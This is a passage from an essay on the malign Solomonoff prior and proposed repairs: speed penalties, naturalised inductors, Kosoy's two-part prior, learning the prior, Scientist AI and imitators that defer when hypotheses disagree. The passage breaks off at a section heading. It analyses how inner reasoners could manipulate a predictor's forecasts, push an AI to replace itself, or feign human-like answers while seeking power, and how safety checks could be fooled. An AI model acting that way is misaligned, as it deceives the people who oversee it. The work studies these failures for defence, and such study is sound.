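Like the original error bound, the theorem allows any finite number of failures. It guarantees that BoMAI's models will be benign from some episode onward, but any finite number of dangerous episodes could come before that. The original version, which did not yet penalise memory, used an "amnesia antechamber" as an extra safeguard. Christiano suspected that the theorem didn't need it, because a model that led BoMAI to tamper with its reward would make a false prediction each time and eventually lose its lead. Cohen answered that his proof doesn't require the agent to try anything dangerous first. That is an advantage, but the papers give only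 informal reasons to expect good behavior before the models become benign.

It is also unclear how a user would choose β. With a very small β, BoMAI begins with models too crude to make it useful or dangerous. Whatever β is, the models improve as episodes accumulate, because accuracy comes to outweigh the fixed penalty. Dai asked whether any value makes BoMAI intelligent enough to help before it becomes dangerous. Cohen advised starting with a penalty that is certainly too strong and relaxing it gradually. Dai replied that the user would still need to know how wide the safe range is, because a disaster could be the first sign of having passed it.

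## Changing what the prior assumes about the predictor's place in the world

A penalty on computation lowers the weight of every slow hypothesis, including true ones. Another family of repairs doesn't penalize running time and instead gives the intended hypothesis the same advantages the agents have. The agents save bits by putting their data where a short bridge rule can read it and by considering only data that someone is using for an important decision. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy suggests that the first saving alone might come to 100 bits, which would multiply the odds in the agents' favor by 2^100. They could then predict wonderful results if the AI replaces itself with a different AI and horrors if it doesn't. If it complied, the original AI would be gone before observation could refute the prediction.

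A repair need not remove the whole lead. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano estimated that a remaining lead of about 30 bits would be tolerable. With a larger lead, the agents hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, and methods that rely on noticing disagreement between serious hypotheses stop working because the intended hypothesis no longer counts as serious. Kosoy likewise proposes first bringing the intended hypothesis into the same range as the malign ones, then handling the remaining uncertainty carefully. Changing what the prior assumes about the predictor is a way of doing the first.

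### An inductor that knows it is one

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor tries several patches and looks for problems with each. In her example, people give an inductor a record x and ask it to predict the bits that a person will send after thinking for a year in a sealed room. A good prediction would give them the result of a year's thought immediately. But Solomonoff induction can't use the fact that somebody has fed x to an inductor, while agents inside its hypotheses can. Taylor notes that a convolutional neural network large enough to simulate the Game of Life would have the same limitation.

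Her first patch is a "naturalised" inductor, which treats itself as part of the world and considers only places where an inductor like itself could be receiving the data. Cohen's honest program makes much the same correction, but it must be longer to do so, by about 30 bits by his guess. In her patch, the designers build the correction into the prior, so no hypothesis needs the extra bits.

Taylor doesn't say how to build such an inductor. In the comments, Kosoy suggests letting hypotheses refer to the inductor's source code for only a small complexity penalty. A bridge rule could then be an instruction to find where this code is running and read its input. Kosoy would also consider supplying models of physics, or even the bridge rules themselves, that hypotheses could use without a large penalty.

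The invented lengths from the earlier comparison of bridge rules can illustrate the effect. The intended hypothesis needed 500 bits for its laws and starting conditions and 500 for its bridge rule, while its rival in another world needed 650 and 320. Suppose the new instruction takes 100 bits and replaces the bridge rule. The intended hypothesis shrinks from 1,000 bits to 600. If the rival's agents run the inductor's code in their simulation, the rival can use the same instruction and shrinks from 970 bits to 750. The intended hypothesis is then 150 bits shorter than its rival instead of 30 bits longer.

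The 100-bit figure may be too low, since the instruction has to identify a running program in the raw physical state of a world. The method also works only for a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction, because a hypothesis has to refer to the predictor's source code. Kosoy points out in the AXRP interview that AIXI is incomputable, so its source code would be infinitely long, and the same is true of a perfect Solomonoff inductor.

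### Copies on computers and copies on planets

This lead is only over agents in other universes. Aliens in the users' own universe share its laws and starting conditions, so they incur no extra complexity penalty. Taylor supposes that some alien civilizations spend part of their resources guessing records like x. They build naturalised inductors, feed them x, and follow it with bits, perhaps a manipulative message, that would let the aliens take over the users' system if the users' inductor predicted them. If the aliens guess well, most of the inductors that have received x belong to them, and the users' inductor will conclude that it is probably one of theirs.

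Under the Solomonoff prior, a single copy of the predictor in an easily described place could outweigh a trillion copies elsewhere. An inductor that counts inductors removes this advantage of location but makes having many copies more valuable. The Oracle in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* has this weakness, and it gives away humanity's territory even though it reasons sensibly about where it might be.

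A test for whether people are real might exclude the aliens' simulated people, but it would not exclude physical copies. Taylor answers that the aliens could then use real planets. Some of the many galaxies could hold the "zoo" Earths that she also used against the speed prior, and nanobots on each planet would influence what the person in the sealed room says. Wei Dai's comparison, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes, also assumes full-scale physical reconstructions with hidden nanobots.

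A natural Earth still differs from a zoo Earth in how much of the universe its people can influence. Taylor's last patch therefore weights each inductor by the importance of the decisions that depend on it. Suppose that there are a million zoo Earths, and that a decision on the natural Earth affects a trillion times as much as a decision on any one of them:

| How the inductor weights its possible locations | Natural Earth | All zoo Earths together | Probability that aliens choose the bits |
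|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 10^6 | 99.9999% |
| By real influence | 10^12 | 10^6 | 0.0001% |
| By a measure that aliens have fooled | 10^12 | 10^18 | 99.9999% |

The aliens can cause the last case by giving every zoo Earth access to a region of space that the measure rates highly but that is really worth little. To prevent this, the designers must know beforehand which parts of the universe matter. For example, they might want to give more weight to inductors near regions where people could live, but finding those regions requires induction. Taylor was pessimistic because the designers would have to get the measure right before they could do any induction, and she reports that Christiano was too.

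Kosoy replied that nobody needs to define the measure by hand if an agent chooses actions by their consequences, the approach that Christiano favors. But the agent must have the right values, and Kosoy acknowledged that aliens could still corrupt those values if the agent learned them by watching a person.

### Kosoy's two-part prior

Kosoy later proposed a prior that would remove the agents' advantage in bridge rules without requiring the inductor to find itself. The proposal came out of an exchange in which Christiano said there was a significant probability that the agents led by 100 bits or more. Kosoy had thought such a lead required our laws of physics to be unusually easy to explain as part of a simulation, but then agreed that shorter bridge rules could be enough.

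Estimates of the intended bridge rule's length differ. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a post about a theory without bridge rules, says the rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Hutter's rough figures suggest it takes fewer, but they leave out most of the code for decoding the observations.

Kosoy's prior generates a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program h from the Solomonoff prior.
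2. Draw a size n with probability proportional to n^(-1-α), where α is a small positive number.
3. Draw a random finite-state machine with n states. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time and moves between its states according to a fixed table, which is filled in at random.
4. Pass the output of h through the machine. What comes out is the predicted data.

The program is meant to supply the physics, which may be short to write down but slow to compute. The machine is meant to supply the bridge rule, which may need a long description but should run quickly. A small α makes large machines common. With α = 0.01, the probability of drawing a machine with at least a million states is about 87%, compared with less than one in a million when α = 1.

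Kosoy reasons that simulators gain nothing from a simple bridge rule if every hypothesis already has a large allowance for a complicated one. If both bridge rules in the invented example carried the same penalty, only the laws and starting conditions would matter, and the intended hypothesis would again lead by 150 bits. Kosoy expects that one could turn this into a theorem that, as α approaches zero, two agents in the same universe who use this prior and have roughly the same information should reach similar conclusions. Agreement is a sensible test because, in the malign-prior story, the user and the AI see the same evidence, but only the AI decides that it is in a simulation, since its prior is defined from its own point of view. Kosoy conjectures a similar theorem for infra-Bayesian physicalism but has proved neither.

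Christiano had earlier considered a prior much like the two-part prior and found a problem with "giant" universes that perform every computation. A very short program can run all possible programs by switching among them. Its output contains the output of every other program, and the bridge rule only has to pick one out. If the prior doesn't penalize complexity in the bridge rule, any program's output can be obtained with only the penalty for this short program, and the preference for simple physics disappears.

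Kosoy answered that picking one out is far from free. To select a program of L bits, the machine needs a particular arrangement of about L states. Suppose that the machine drawn has n states, many more than L. Each state has two arrows, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1, so the arrangement fixes 2L arrows, and each points to the right state with probability 1/n. There are about n^L ways to choose which states play the L parts. The probability of finding the arrangement somewhere in the machine is therefore about

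n^L × n^(-2L) = n^-L.

For a program of 100 bits and a machine with a million states, this is 10^-600, a penalty of nearly 2,000 bits. Drawing the same program directly in the first step carries a penalty of 100 bits. A hypothesis that has the machine select the physics therefore has far less weight than one that puts the physics in the program.

This deals with the giant universes, but it casts doubt on the rest of the proposal. A bridge rule that reads a camera may also need a particular arrangement of states, in which case the same calculation applies. If the camera's rule needs 50 states and the agents' rule needs 20, the agents' rule has an advantage of a factor of n^30, or about 600 bits when n is a million. Step 2 makes large machines likely as a group but doesn't make any particular one likely, so the proposal works only if a great many different machines read the camera about equally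 well. Kosoy's sketch doesn't show that they would.

The agents can also avoid the large machines. Their program h can contain its own short bridge rule, as before, and a one-state machine can copy the output unchanged. With α = 0.01, a one-state machine has a probability of about 1%, so using one adds only about 7 bits, plus a few more to make it copy correctly. A much smaller α would add more bits. Kosoy grants that the new prior differs from an ordinary simplicity prior only by a constant factor, but whether a prior is malign also depends on constant factors, so the change could still be enough to fix the problem.

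### Hiding the machine from the agents

The agents' other advantage comes from considering only data that matter. Part of this advantage depends on how important the data are, and part on knowing which universal machine the user has. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests letting very precise historical data determine the machine, which is meant to remove the second part. If it works, no civilization has a special reason to care about this decision.

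On the earlier estimates, this would cut the agents' saving from at least 145 bits to 125, just short of the 128 bits needed to specify their universe. The 128-bit figure also depends on using a machine on which the Game of Life takes only 6 bytes. On a machine drawn at random, it might take 32 bytes, which would put these agents another 208 bits behind. But some other universe with agents in it might have a short program on that machine.

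One of the two assumptions Xu names behind the idea is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in universes with a lot of computing power. A further difficulty is that agents already have to reproduce the user's record almost perfectly to keep their lead. If that record contains the data that determine the machine, any agents accurate enough to be dangerous already know the machine. The idea therefore works only if the data are harder to reproduce than the record itself.

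The other assumption is that agents in different universes can't coordinate. Suppose there are a million civilizations, and each has a short description on one machine in a million. A civilization acting alone has a one-in-a-million chance that its effort will matter, so it may not try. If they all agree to pursue a compromise goal, each can prepare for the decision, and whichever one has a short description on the chosen machine will act for the rest. They would have to reach this agreement by acausal trade.

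The invariance theorem also limits what randomising can achieve. If every machine in the pool can run the others' programs with an interpreter of at most c bits, the agents' weight varies by at most a factor of 2^c between machines, so hiding the machine reduces their weight by at most about that factor. A pool varied enough to reduce the agents' weight by a factor of 2^30 can also reduce the intended hypothesis's weight by the same factor, if the draw is unlucky.

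### Is a nearly right prior good enough?

Christiano regards Kosoy's proposal as an attempt to write down the right universal prior, an approach that scares him. He expects any prior that people write down to be wrong in more ways than they have noticed. Besides bridge rules and importance, he mentions the choice of programming language and the logical facts that agents learn as they evolve, which the prior doesn't take into account. He fears that unless the designers get everything right, an attacker will be able to exploit the remaining errors. He concedes that they only have to get close enough to keep the agents' lead manageable, but he would rather have a method that finds an improvement whenever the reasoners inside its hypotheses do, so that nobody has to list the errors in advance.

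Kosoy thinks that most errors would do little harm. An error in the prior gives extra weight to universes that fit the error, but attackers who evolved in such a universe will tend to make the same error. Suppose the prior gives 20 bits too much weight to worlds made of cells on a grid. Attackers from grid worlds gain 20 bits. But if they make the same mistake, they expect users to live in grid worlds too and direct most of their effort there. Targeting a user who lives elsewhere then takes them about 20 extra bits, which cancels the gain.

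This works only for errors that the attackers share. The agents in Christiano's story understand that the user's prior is particular to the user, so they can correct for it when they choose their targets and still keep the extra weight. Kosoy's argument seems sound for attackers who inherit a bias without examining it, but Christiano worries about attackers who have had a billion years to examine their biases.

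Kosoy also argues that a rough match between the written prior and the one people actually hold should be enough, just as any two universal machines that aren't too crazy give similar priors. But the errors in the match can total no more than about 30 bits. Ten remaining errors of 3 bits each would reach that limit if they all favored the agents, and neither Kosoy nor Christiano has estimated how many there would be.

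## Excluding hypotheses that people cannot read

Finding and deleting the dangerous hypotheses would be a simpler plan than correcting the prior. A designer could go through the programs in order of length, remove any that contain a scheming reasoner, and take the weighted vote of the rest. This requires a test that can predict a program's behavior from its text, and no such test works on every program.

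### What a filter can and can't do

No computer can determine, for every program, whether it will ever start giving false forecasts. For any program P, we can write a program Q that gives accurate forecasts while running P in the background, one step at a time, and switches to false forecasts if P finishes. Testing Q for false forecasts would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can determine for every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

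A time limit removes this obstacle, because we can run each program until the limit and look at its forecasts. But someone still has to know which forecasts are false, and nobody knows that at the decisive step.

Rice's theorem also permits a stricter filter, which admits only programs whose form guarantees the required property. Such a filter can be safe, but it also removes good hypotheses. For example, if it admits only programs whose form guarantees that they keep printing forever, a diagonal argument like Putnam's gives a computable sequence that no admitted program prints.

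Filtering out agents is harder still. Agents could arise in the Game of Life even though its rules don't mention them, so a filter that was sure to exclude them would have to ban all computed universes, including a computed version of ours. Banning every hypothesis that models a goal-directed being would also remove the intended hypothesis whenever the record contains what people say and do.

Christiano objects that deleting the reasoners makes the predictor weaker, because it loses the better prior that gave them their weight. This objection would apply even to a perfect filter, and anyone who wanted better forecasts would then have a reason to switch the filter off.

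### The competitive prior

In 2020 Christiano proposed a remedy, a *competitive prior*, which no reasoner inside its hypotheses can predictably improve on. If the outer prior already accounts for everything such a reasoner would consider before seeing data, going through the reasoner only makes a hypothesis longer.

The earlier comparison of lengths shows how good the outer prior must be. The direct description took 1,000 bits, and the indirect one took 970, with 300 for the reasoner and 670 under the reasoner's own prior. If a better outer prior reduced the direct description to 900 bits, it would be 70 bits shorter than the indirect one, even though the reasoner's prior would still be better by 230 bits. The outer prior can therefore be worse than the reasoner's by any amount less than the length of the reasoner, here 300 bits. But a better outer prior might also shorten the reasoner, which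 would reduce this margin.

Christiano calls finding the right prior "plan A" because he expects any other arrangement to be unstable. With an inferior prior, the designers must keep preventing the system from moving to a more efficient one, which he describes as a permanent uphill struggle. He doesn't expect a neural network ever to use the ideal prior, since it has limited computing power and relies on many approximations. He wants the prior to be as good as the learning process allows. If a network learns a better prior than the one it started with, its designers can't blame the network's limits for the inferior starting prior.

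"Better" here means what people would endorse, which nobody can write down or compute. Christiano therefore proposed a procedure that adds people's judgements to the prior one small question at a time.

### Learning the prior

He named the procedure "learning the prior". In his example, D is a set of past forecasting questions with known answers, and D* is a set of important questions about the coming years. The usual method fits a network to D and applies it to D*. How the network generalises depends on details such as its architecture and training method, which have little to do with what a thoughtful person would conclude from D.

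If D were small, one could hire a forecaster to study it and answer the new questions. But D may contain billions of examples. Christiano's solution is to search for a body of background claims, Z, that summarises the lessons of D in a form people can use. The best Z has the highest value of

log2 Prior(Z) + the sum of log2 P(y | x, Z) over all questions x in D with answers y.

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find Z before they look at the data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would assign to the answer y if they assumed Z was true. Nobody has to read D, because each judgement concerns either Z or what Z implies about a single question.

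Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and renamed it imitative generalisation. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, sets out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Ask people how plausible various candidate Zs are, and train a model to predict their judgements. In practice, people would compare pairs of candidates instead of stating probabilities.
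2. Ask people how likely various answers are if a given Z is true, and train a model to predict these judgements too.
3. Search for the Z with the highest score according to both models. As the search reaches new kinds of Z, collect more judgements about them and retrain.
4. Give the winning Z to people and have them answer a random sample of the new questions. Train a model on their answers, and use it for the rest.

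The method still relies mostly on machine learning, but uses it only to imitate people on questions drawn from the same pool as the ones they answered. People use Z to generalize from the old questions to the new ones.

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical exposition of the scheme, points out that the winning Z is the one people would find most probable after a full Bayesian update on D, if their judgements are consistent. Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how fast a disease spreads.

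### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the difference with photographs of dogs. The people labelling a new set of photographs can't identify every breed, but they have an older set that is already labelled. Every husky in the older set stands on snow, while some in the new set stand on grass. Two rules fit the older set: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "if the lower half of the picture is white, it is a husky".

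Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collection has 100 photographs. People using the wolf rule give the correct label a probability of 95% each time, and people using the snow rule give it 99%, because white pixels are easier to judge than resemblance to a wolf. Suppose also that the snow rule is much simpler for a network to represent, while people find it much less plausible:

| Rule | Penalty in the network's prior | Penalty in people's prior | Loss on 100 photographs | Total for an ordinary fit | Total for a human-judged Z |
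|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | 200 bits | 10 bits | 7.4 bits | 207.4 | 17.4 |
| White lower half | 20 bits | 40 bits | 1.4 bits | 21.4 | 41.4 |

The ordinary fit will misclassify a husky on grass because it scores the snow rule 186 bits better than the wolf rule. The human-judged search will classify the husky correctly, since the wolf rule scores 24 bits better there.

People's prior favors the wolf rule by only a fixed number of bits, though, so a larger collection can outweigh it. With 1,000 photographs, the wolf rule's loss rises to 74 bits and the snow rule's to 14.5, and the snow rule wins by about 30 bits even under people's prior. The search would need to find a better Z, which adds to the wolf rule a remark that the dogs on snow in this collection happen to be huskies. If the remark takes 10 bits, this Z fits the old photographs as well as the snow rule does and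 beats it by 20 bits overall under people's prior, and people would know not to apply the remark to the new photographs.

### Too large to read, too large to score

A few sentences are enough in the husky example, but to compete with a large network, Z must contain about as much knowledge as the network does. Christiano first imagined Z as a text of perhaps trillions of words. Nobody would write it out; a second model would produce any requested word, and people would explore the text with AI assistance. In *amplification*, for instance, AI assistants answer parts of a question so that a person can answer the whole, and in *debate*, two AI systems argue and a person judges. Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing so much knowledge this way, and came to expect that Z would have to be about as large as the network's parameters and share some of the network's structure.

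Barnes doubts that text can efficiently convey everything a vision model has learned, or teach a person how proteins fold. Z could instead be a network with notes attached, such as "this unit detects dog ears". People could then use parts of the network without understanding every calculation, much as a blind person could label photographs using reliable detectors for tails and floppy ears.

But the notes have to be true. If someone relabels the snow detector as a husky detector, the network does just as well on the old photographs. Barnes hopes that people would use their prior to catch this, because they would see the supposed husky detector respond without any sign of ears, tail or fur. Whether people can inspect a large network this closely is also the central problem of interpretability research. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the scheme may therefore amount to an existing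 proposal called microscope AI, in which people study a trained network to gain the knowledge it contains and never use the network to make decisions.

Even if people could consult a huge Z, they would have trouble giving it a probability. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, 2022) starts from four slightly different ways of saying that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also with probability 0.9, lowers the probability that all five are true to about 0.8. But a model that generates statements can produce a gradual series of sentences leading from huskies to tomatoes, with no natural place to divide them into independent groups.

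Mistaking dependent claims for independent ones can cause large errors. If a claim has a probability of 0.9, a thousand paraphrases of it should carry a total penalty of 0.15 bits. Treating them as independent would give a penalty of 152 bits, several times the 30-bit lead that decided the earlier examples.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that people can't always work out the probability of a whole body of claims from judgements about small groups of them. The claims "the roll was 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2. Any two of them are true together with a probability of 1/4, and so are all three. Replacing the last claim with "2 or 3" leaves the probability of every single claim and every pair unchanged, but all three can no longer be true at once. A dishonest debater could therefore cite accurate figures about every pair to support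 a body of claims that contradicts itself.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested in discussion with Irving that debate could handle the problem. If two systems disagree about the probability of Z, they can split Z in half, find which half they disagree about, and continue until they reach a single sentence. But the probability of that sentence depends on everything else in Z, and neither researcher could say what a debate about that would look like. Irving thinks an approximate method might still be safe if people understood how it fails and left a safety margin. He compares this to numerical methods that keep rounding errors small for every input, so even a very intelligent opponent can't find one that breaks them.

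A successful method would improve on ordinary debate by checking for consistency across questions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, while higher minimum wages make sense only if it doesn't. A system could win one debate by arguing for stimulus and another by arguing for higher minimum wages. If both conclusions had to follow from a single Z, someone could notice the contradiction.

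### Persuasive text and hidden failures

The search selects text that people rate highly, so it also selects text that they overrate. Suppose one candidate in a million is misleading but so well written that people overrate it by 40 bits. A search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand of these, each with a larger advantage than the wolf rule had over the snow rule. More computing power makes this worse unless people's judgement improves at the same rate. Christiano relies on amplification and debate to improve people's judgement, so these methods must produce sound judgements of plausibility as well as correct answers.

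A reader asked how anyone could learn a prior known to be safe with a learning method whose own prior might be malign. An agent with influence over that method would have a strong reason to make the learned prior look harmless. Christiano answered a similar question by saying that the networks in his scheme learn only to imitate people, on random samples of the questions they will face, and that ordinary training is reliable in that setting. He conceded that this guarantees good behavior only on average. For example, suppose people check answers to N questions and the system then answers 10N more. A model that gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) each time has about a 90% chance of passing the check, and then about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in use.

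He regards such rare failures as a separate problem that would need something like adversarial training. In his view, learning the prior reduces the harder problem to this one, because without a learned prior nobody would know the right answers even in typical cases. Shah similarly noted that rewarding a system for generalising as people do doesn't ensure that it will. It might seek power and answer as people would only while that served its goals. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees that the scheme does little about this danger, one of the two that motivated it.

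An opaque network might also still predict better than any Z that people can understand. Users of Christiano's scheme would then give up accuracy for readability, so his reasons against deleting hypotheses would apply to his own scheme. He accepts that Z has to match what an ordinary network learns from the same data, and isn't sure this is possible.

No experiment has answered these questions. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as a research proposal rather than an algorithm and reports no tests. In a later interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, she said that no version she had in mind seemed likely to work, though the direction seemed right.

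### Leake's prior over beliefs

Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a prior over what a person believes instead of over programs. The proposal concerns an imagined chatbot that needs a model of its user to work out what the user would say after a very long period of reflection. If the chatbot draws that model from a simplicity prior over programs, malign hypotheses may dominate and produce text that manipulates the real user or exploits flaws in the hardware.

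Leake's *epistemic state prior* describes the user by the probability they give to each statement at each point in the conversation. It treats statements as sentences, because people can be unsure of things that logic settles. A particular digit of π is either 7 or it isn't, but a user who hasn't calculated it may reasonably give the claim "it is 7" a probability of 10%. The prior then adds loose expectations about the user's beliefs:

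- They are exactly right about statements that are trivially true or false.
- They are uncertain about a statement unless something suggests otherwise.
- They change slowly, by about a certain number of bits of information per second.
- They tend towards logical consistency without fully reaching it.

The user can narrow down the chatbot's model of them by making claims in the conversation, which the chatbot treats as evidence about that model. In one of Leake's examples, the user claims that if the chatbot asks them to repeat a piece of text, there is a 90% chance that they will.

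The proposal is attractive because its prior still limits how much information a hypothesis contains, but doesn't measure this by program length, the measure that gives the simulated agents their advantage. Leake calls the formulas sketches and says they don't yet fit together. She also notes that one way of formalising logical consistency, by weighting sets of inference rules by their complexity, comes close to weighting programs by length again. The chatbot depends on an imaginary oracle that finds good answers without pursuing any aim of its own, so the proposal assumes away much of the danger from inner reasoners. A user's claims about their own future behavior may also be wrong, particularly about what they would say after long reflection.

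### Scientist AI

The largest current programme of this kind is Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues introduced it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that the system's theories should tend to be readable because, like human scientists, it prefers compact theories that predict well and take little computation to use.

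Compactness alone doesn't support this conclusion. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a few bytes, but nobody can tell by reading them what agents in that world would decide. The preference for hypotheses that need little computation helps more, though it has the limits of any such penalty.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version in which readability no longer depends only on this tendency. The system assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Before training, a separate process rewrites the data to distinguish facts from claims. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the Society wrote this. The claim itself becomes a separate statement, whose probability the system has to estimate.

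To answer a difficult question, the Explainer proposes a few relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof. The main model, the Predictor, estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages its answer over several such sets of statements. Whenever someone in the data makes a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations. People can then ask whether a claim is true instead of what someone would say about it.

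This resembles a learned Z made of readable statements, but the statements' plausibility comes from a prior that favors short descriptions, not from people's judgment. The hypotheses are causal models, which Bengio and colleagues define as programs that specify how each statement's truth depends on others. These programs can have any length, and every one keeps some weight. The design therefore restricts the language of the predictions but doesn't exclude opaque hypotheses. For example, a program could compute a universe of agents and use their message to set the truth value of the statement "this drug is safe".

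Bengio and colleagues consider that an explanation involving a malicious agent could come to dominate. They reply that people could discover this by asking for explanations, and that a system that assigned high probability to such an agent would also predict harm from it. A safety check that withholds any answer predicted to raise the risk of harm too much would then become more cautious.

That check works for an agent the system expects to act in our world, but not for agents whose only influence is the forecast itself. Under their hypothesis, the drug is safe, so the check finds no danger and releases the answer. Bengio and colleagues also measure danger by the probability of harm that an ideal Bayesian with their prior would assign. If malign hypotheses dominated that ideal, a Predictor that matched it perfectly could count as safe. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are relative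 to this ideal, and that whether it recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question.

For Predictors that fall short of the ideal, the main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous one to at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Nobody can directly compute either number, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. In their example, a chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the safety check misses the danger 100 times for each user. If each error independently had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000.

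They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only an illustration. But one inner reasoner could cause all 10,000 errors, and the probability of the whole pattern would then be the probability that training produces that reasoner. The argument also excludes harms that a single wrong answer could cause, and one wrong answer was enough in the two-hypothesis example.

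Christiano argued that predicting what the trainer will accept may take less code than honestly translating what a model knows. Bengio and colleagues expect the reverse, because one fact about the world can explain measurements, paraphrases and claims by many different people, while a statement with a hidden second meaning needs a longer description to fit them all. They call this an assumption to test, and suggest checking whether the system answers consistently when people reword or translate a question, and whether it distinguishes "this is true" from "people say this". The paper reports no such tests. These tests would be informative about ordinary questions, but a system that answers as its trainer expects could also pass them wherever the trainer knows what a consistent answer looks like.

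## Keeping every hypothesis but deferring when they disagree

Another repair leaves the prior alone and changes how the predictor uses its updated weights. The predictor acts when all the hypotheses above some threshold agree, and defers to a person when they don't. A malign hypothesis can steer a prediction only by disagreeing with the intended one. If both are still under consideration at that step, the predictor can detect the disagreement without interpreting either hypothesis or determining which is right. How much of the person's time this takes depends mostly on how far the malign hypotheses outweigh the intended one.

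### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a policy, which gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the policies by posterior weight, updating only on actions that the demonstrator chose.
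2. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all heavier ones. The designer sets α, a small number, in advance.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the demonstrator is a pharmacist who either fills a prescription or phones the doctor about it, α is 0.1, and only three hypotheses remain. The percentages are invented.

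| Hypothesis | Weight | Routine prescription | Dangerous prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 65% | Fill 90%, phone 10% | Fill 100% |
| Intended | 30% | Fill 80%, phone 20% | Phone 100% |
| Third | 5% | Fill 50%, phone 50% | Fill 50%, phone 50% |
| What the imitator does | | Fill 80%, phone 10%, ask 10% | Ask 100% |

The third hypothesis has a weight below the 10% threshold, so the imitator ignores it. The other two predict different actions for the dangerous prescription, so the imitator asks the pharmacist. The pharmacist phones the doctor, which eliminates the malign hypothesis. An ordinary weighted vote would have given a 67.5% probability to filling the prescription.

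With α at 0.4, the intended hypothesis would need a weight of 38% to be kept, so the imitator would drop it and fill the dangerous prescription without asking. The malign hypothesis would then keep its 65% weight, because the imitator learns only from the pharmacist's own choices and not from its own mistakes.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that this policy stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 - α/w. This is because the reciprocal of its posterior weight starts at 1/w and on average never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in 100,000, the risk of ever dropping the true policy is at most 1%.

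As long as the true policy is in the set, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the imitator asks with probability θ, asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. The action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, and anything the demonstrator would never do has probability zero.

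The bound on questions concerns the cube of θ:

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend towards zero, although the number of questions can still be infinite. If θ fell like 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would be finite but the expected number of questions would not.

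In a simulated test, the demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who left if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10^-14. Over 20 runs, it asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, and no client left. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this test is about 2 × 10^50, which is too loose to explain the good result. A companion theorem, that unlikely events stay unlikely, is just as loose. With these numbers, it covers only events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than 1/N, where N has more than 10^19 digits. Cohen and colleagues suspect that better bounds exist.

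The results assume that the demonstrator's policy is among the hypotheses. This is less demanding here than for a predictor of the whole world, because the imitator can be larger than the person it models. The strongest results also assume that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Finally, the designer must set α well below w without knowing w. A reader of Cohen's post announcing the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), gave an example of what can happen when α is too large. With 10^10 equally weighted policies and an α of 10^-4, the imitator keeps only 10,000 policies, so the true one has one chance in a million of being included. If all the others agree on a moment to kill the demonstrator, the imitator finds no disagreement and acts without asking. Its later questions get no answer, and it converges on the theory that the demonstrator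 always intended to be killed. With an α of 10^-11, the imitator keeps every policy, including the true one, so it detects the disagreement and asks before acting.

Some assumption of this sort seems unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose mistakes may be irreparable. They prove that in general such an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can reduce its rate of asking to zero over time without this risk.

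### The ratio that decides the number of questions

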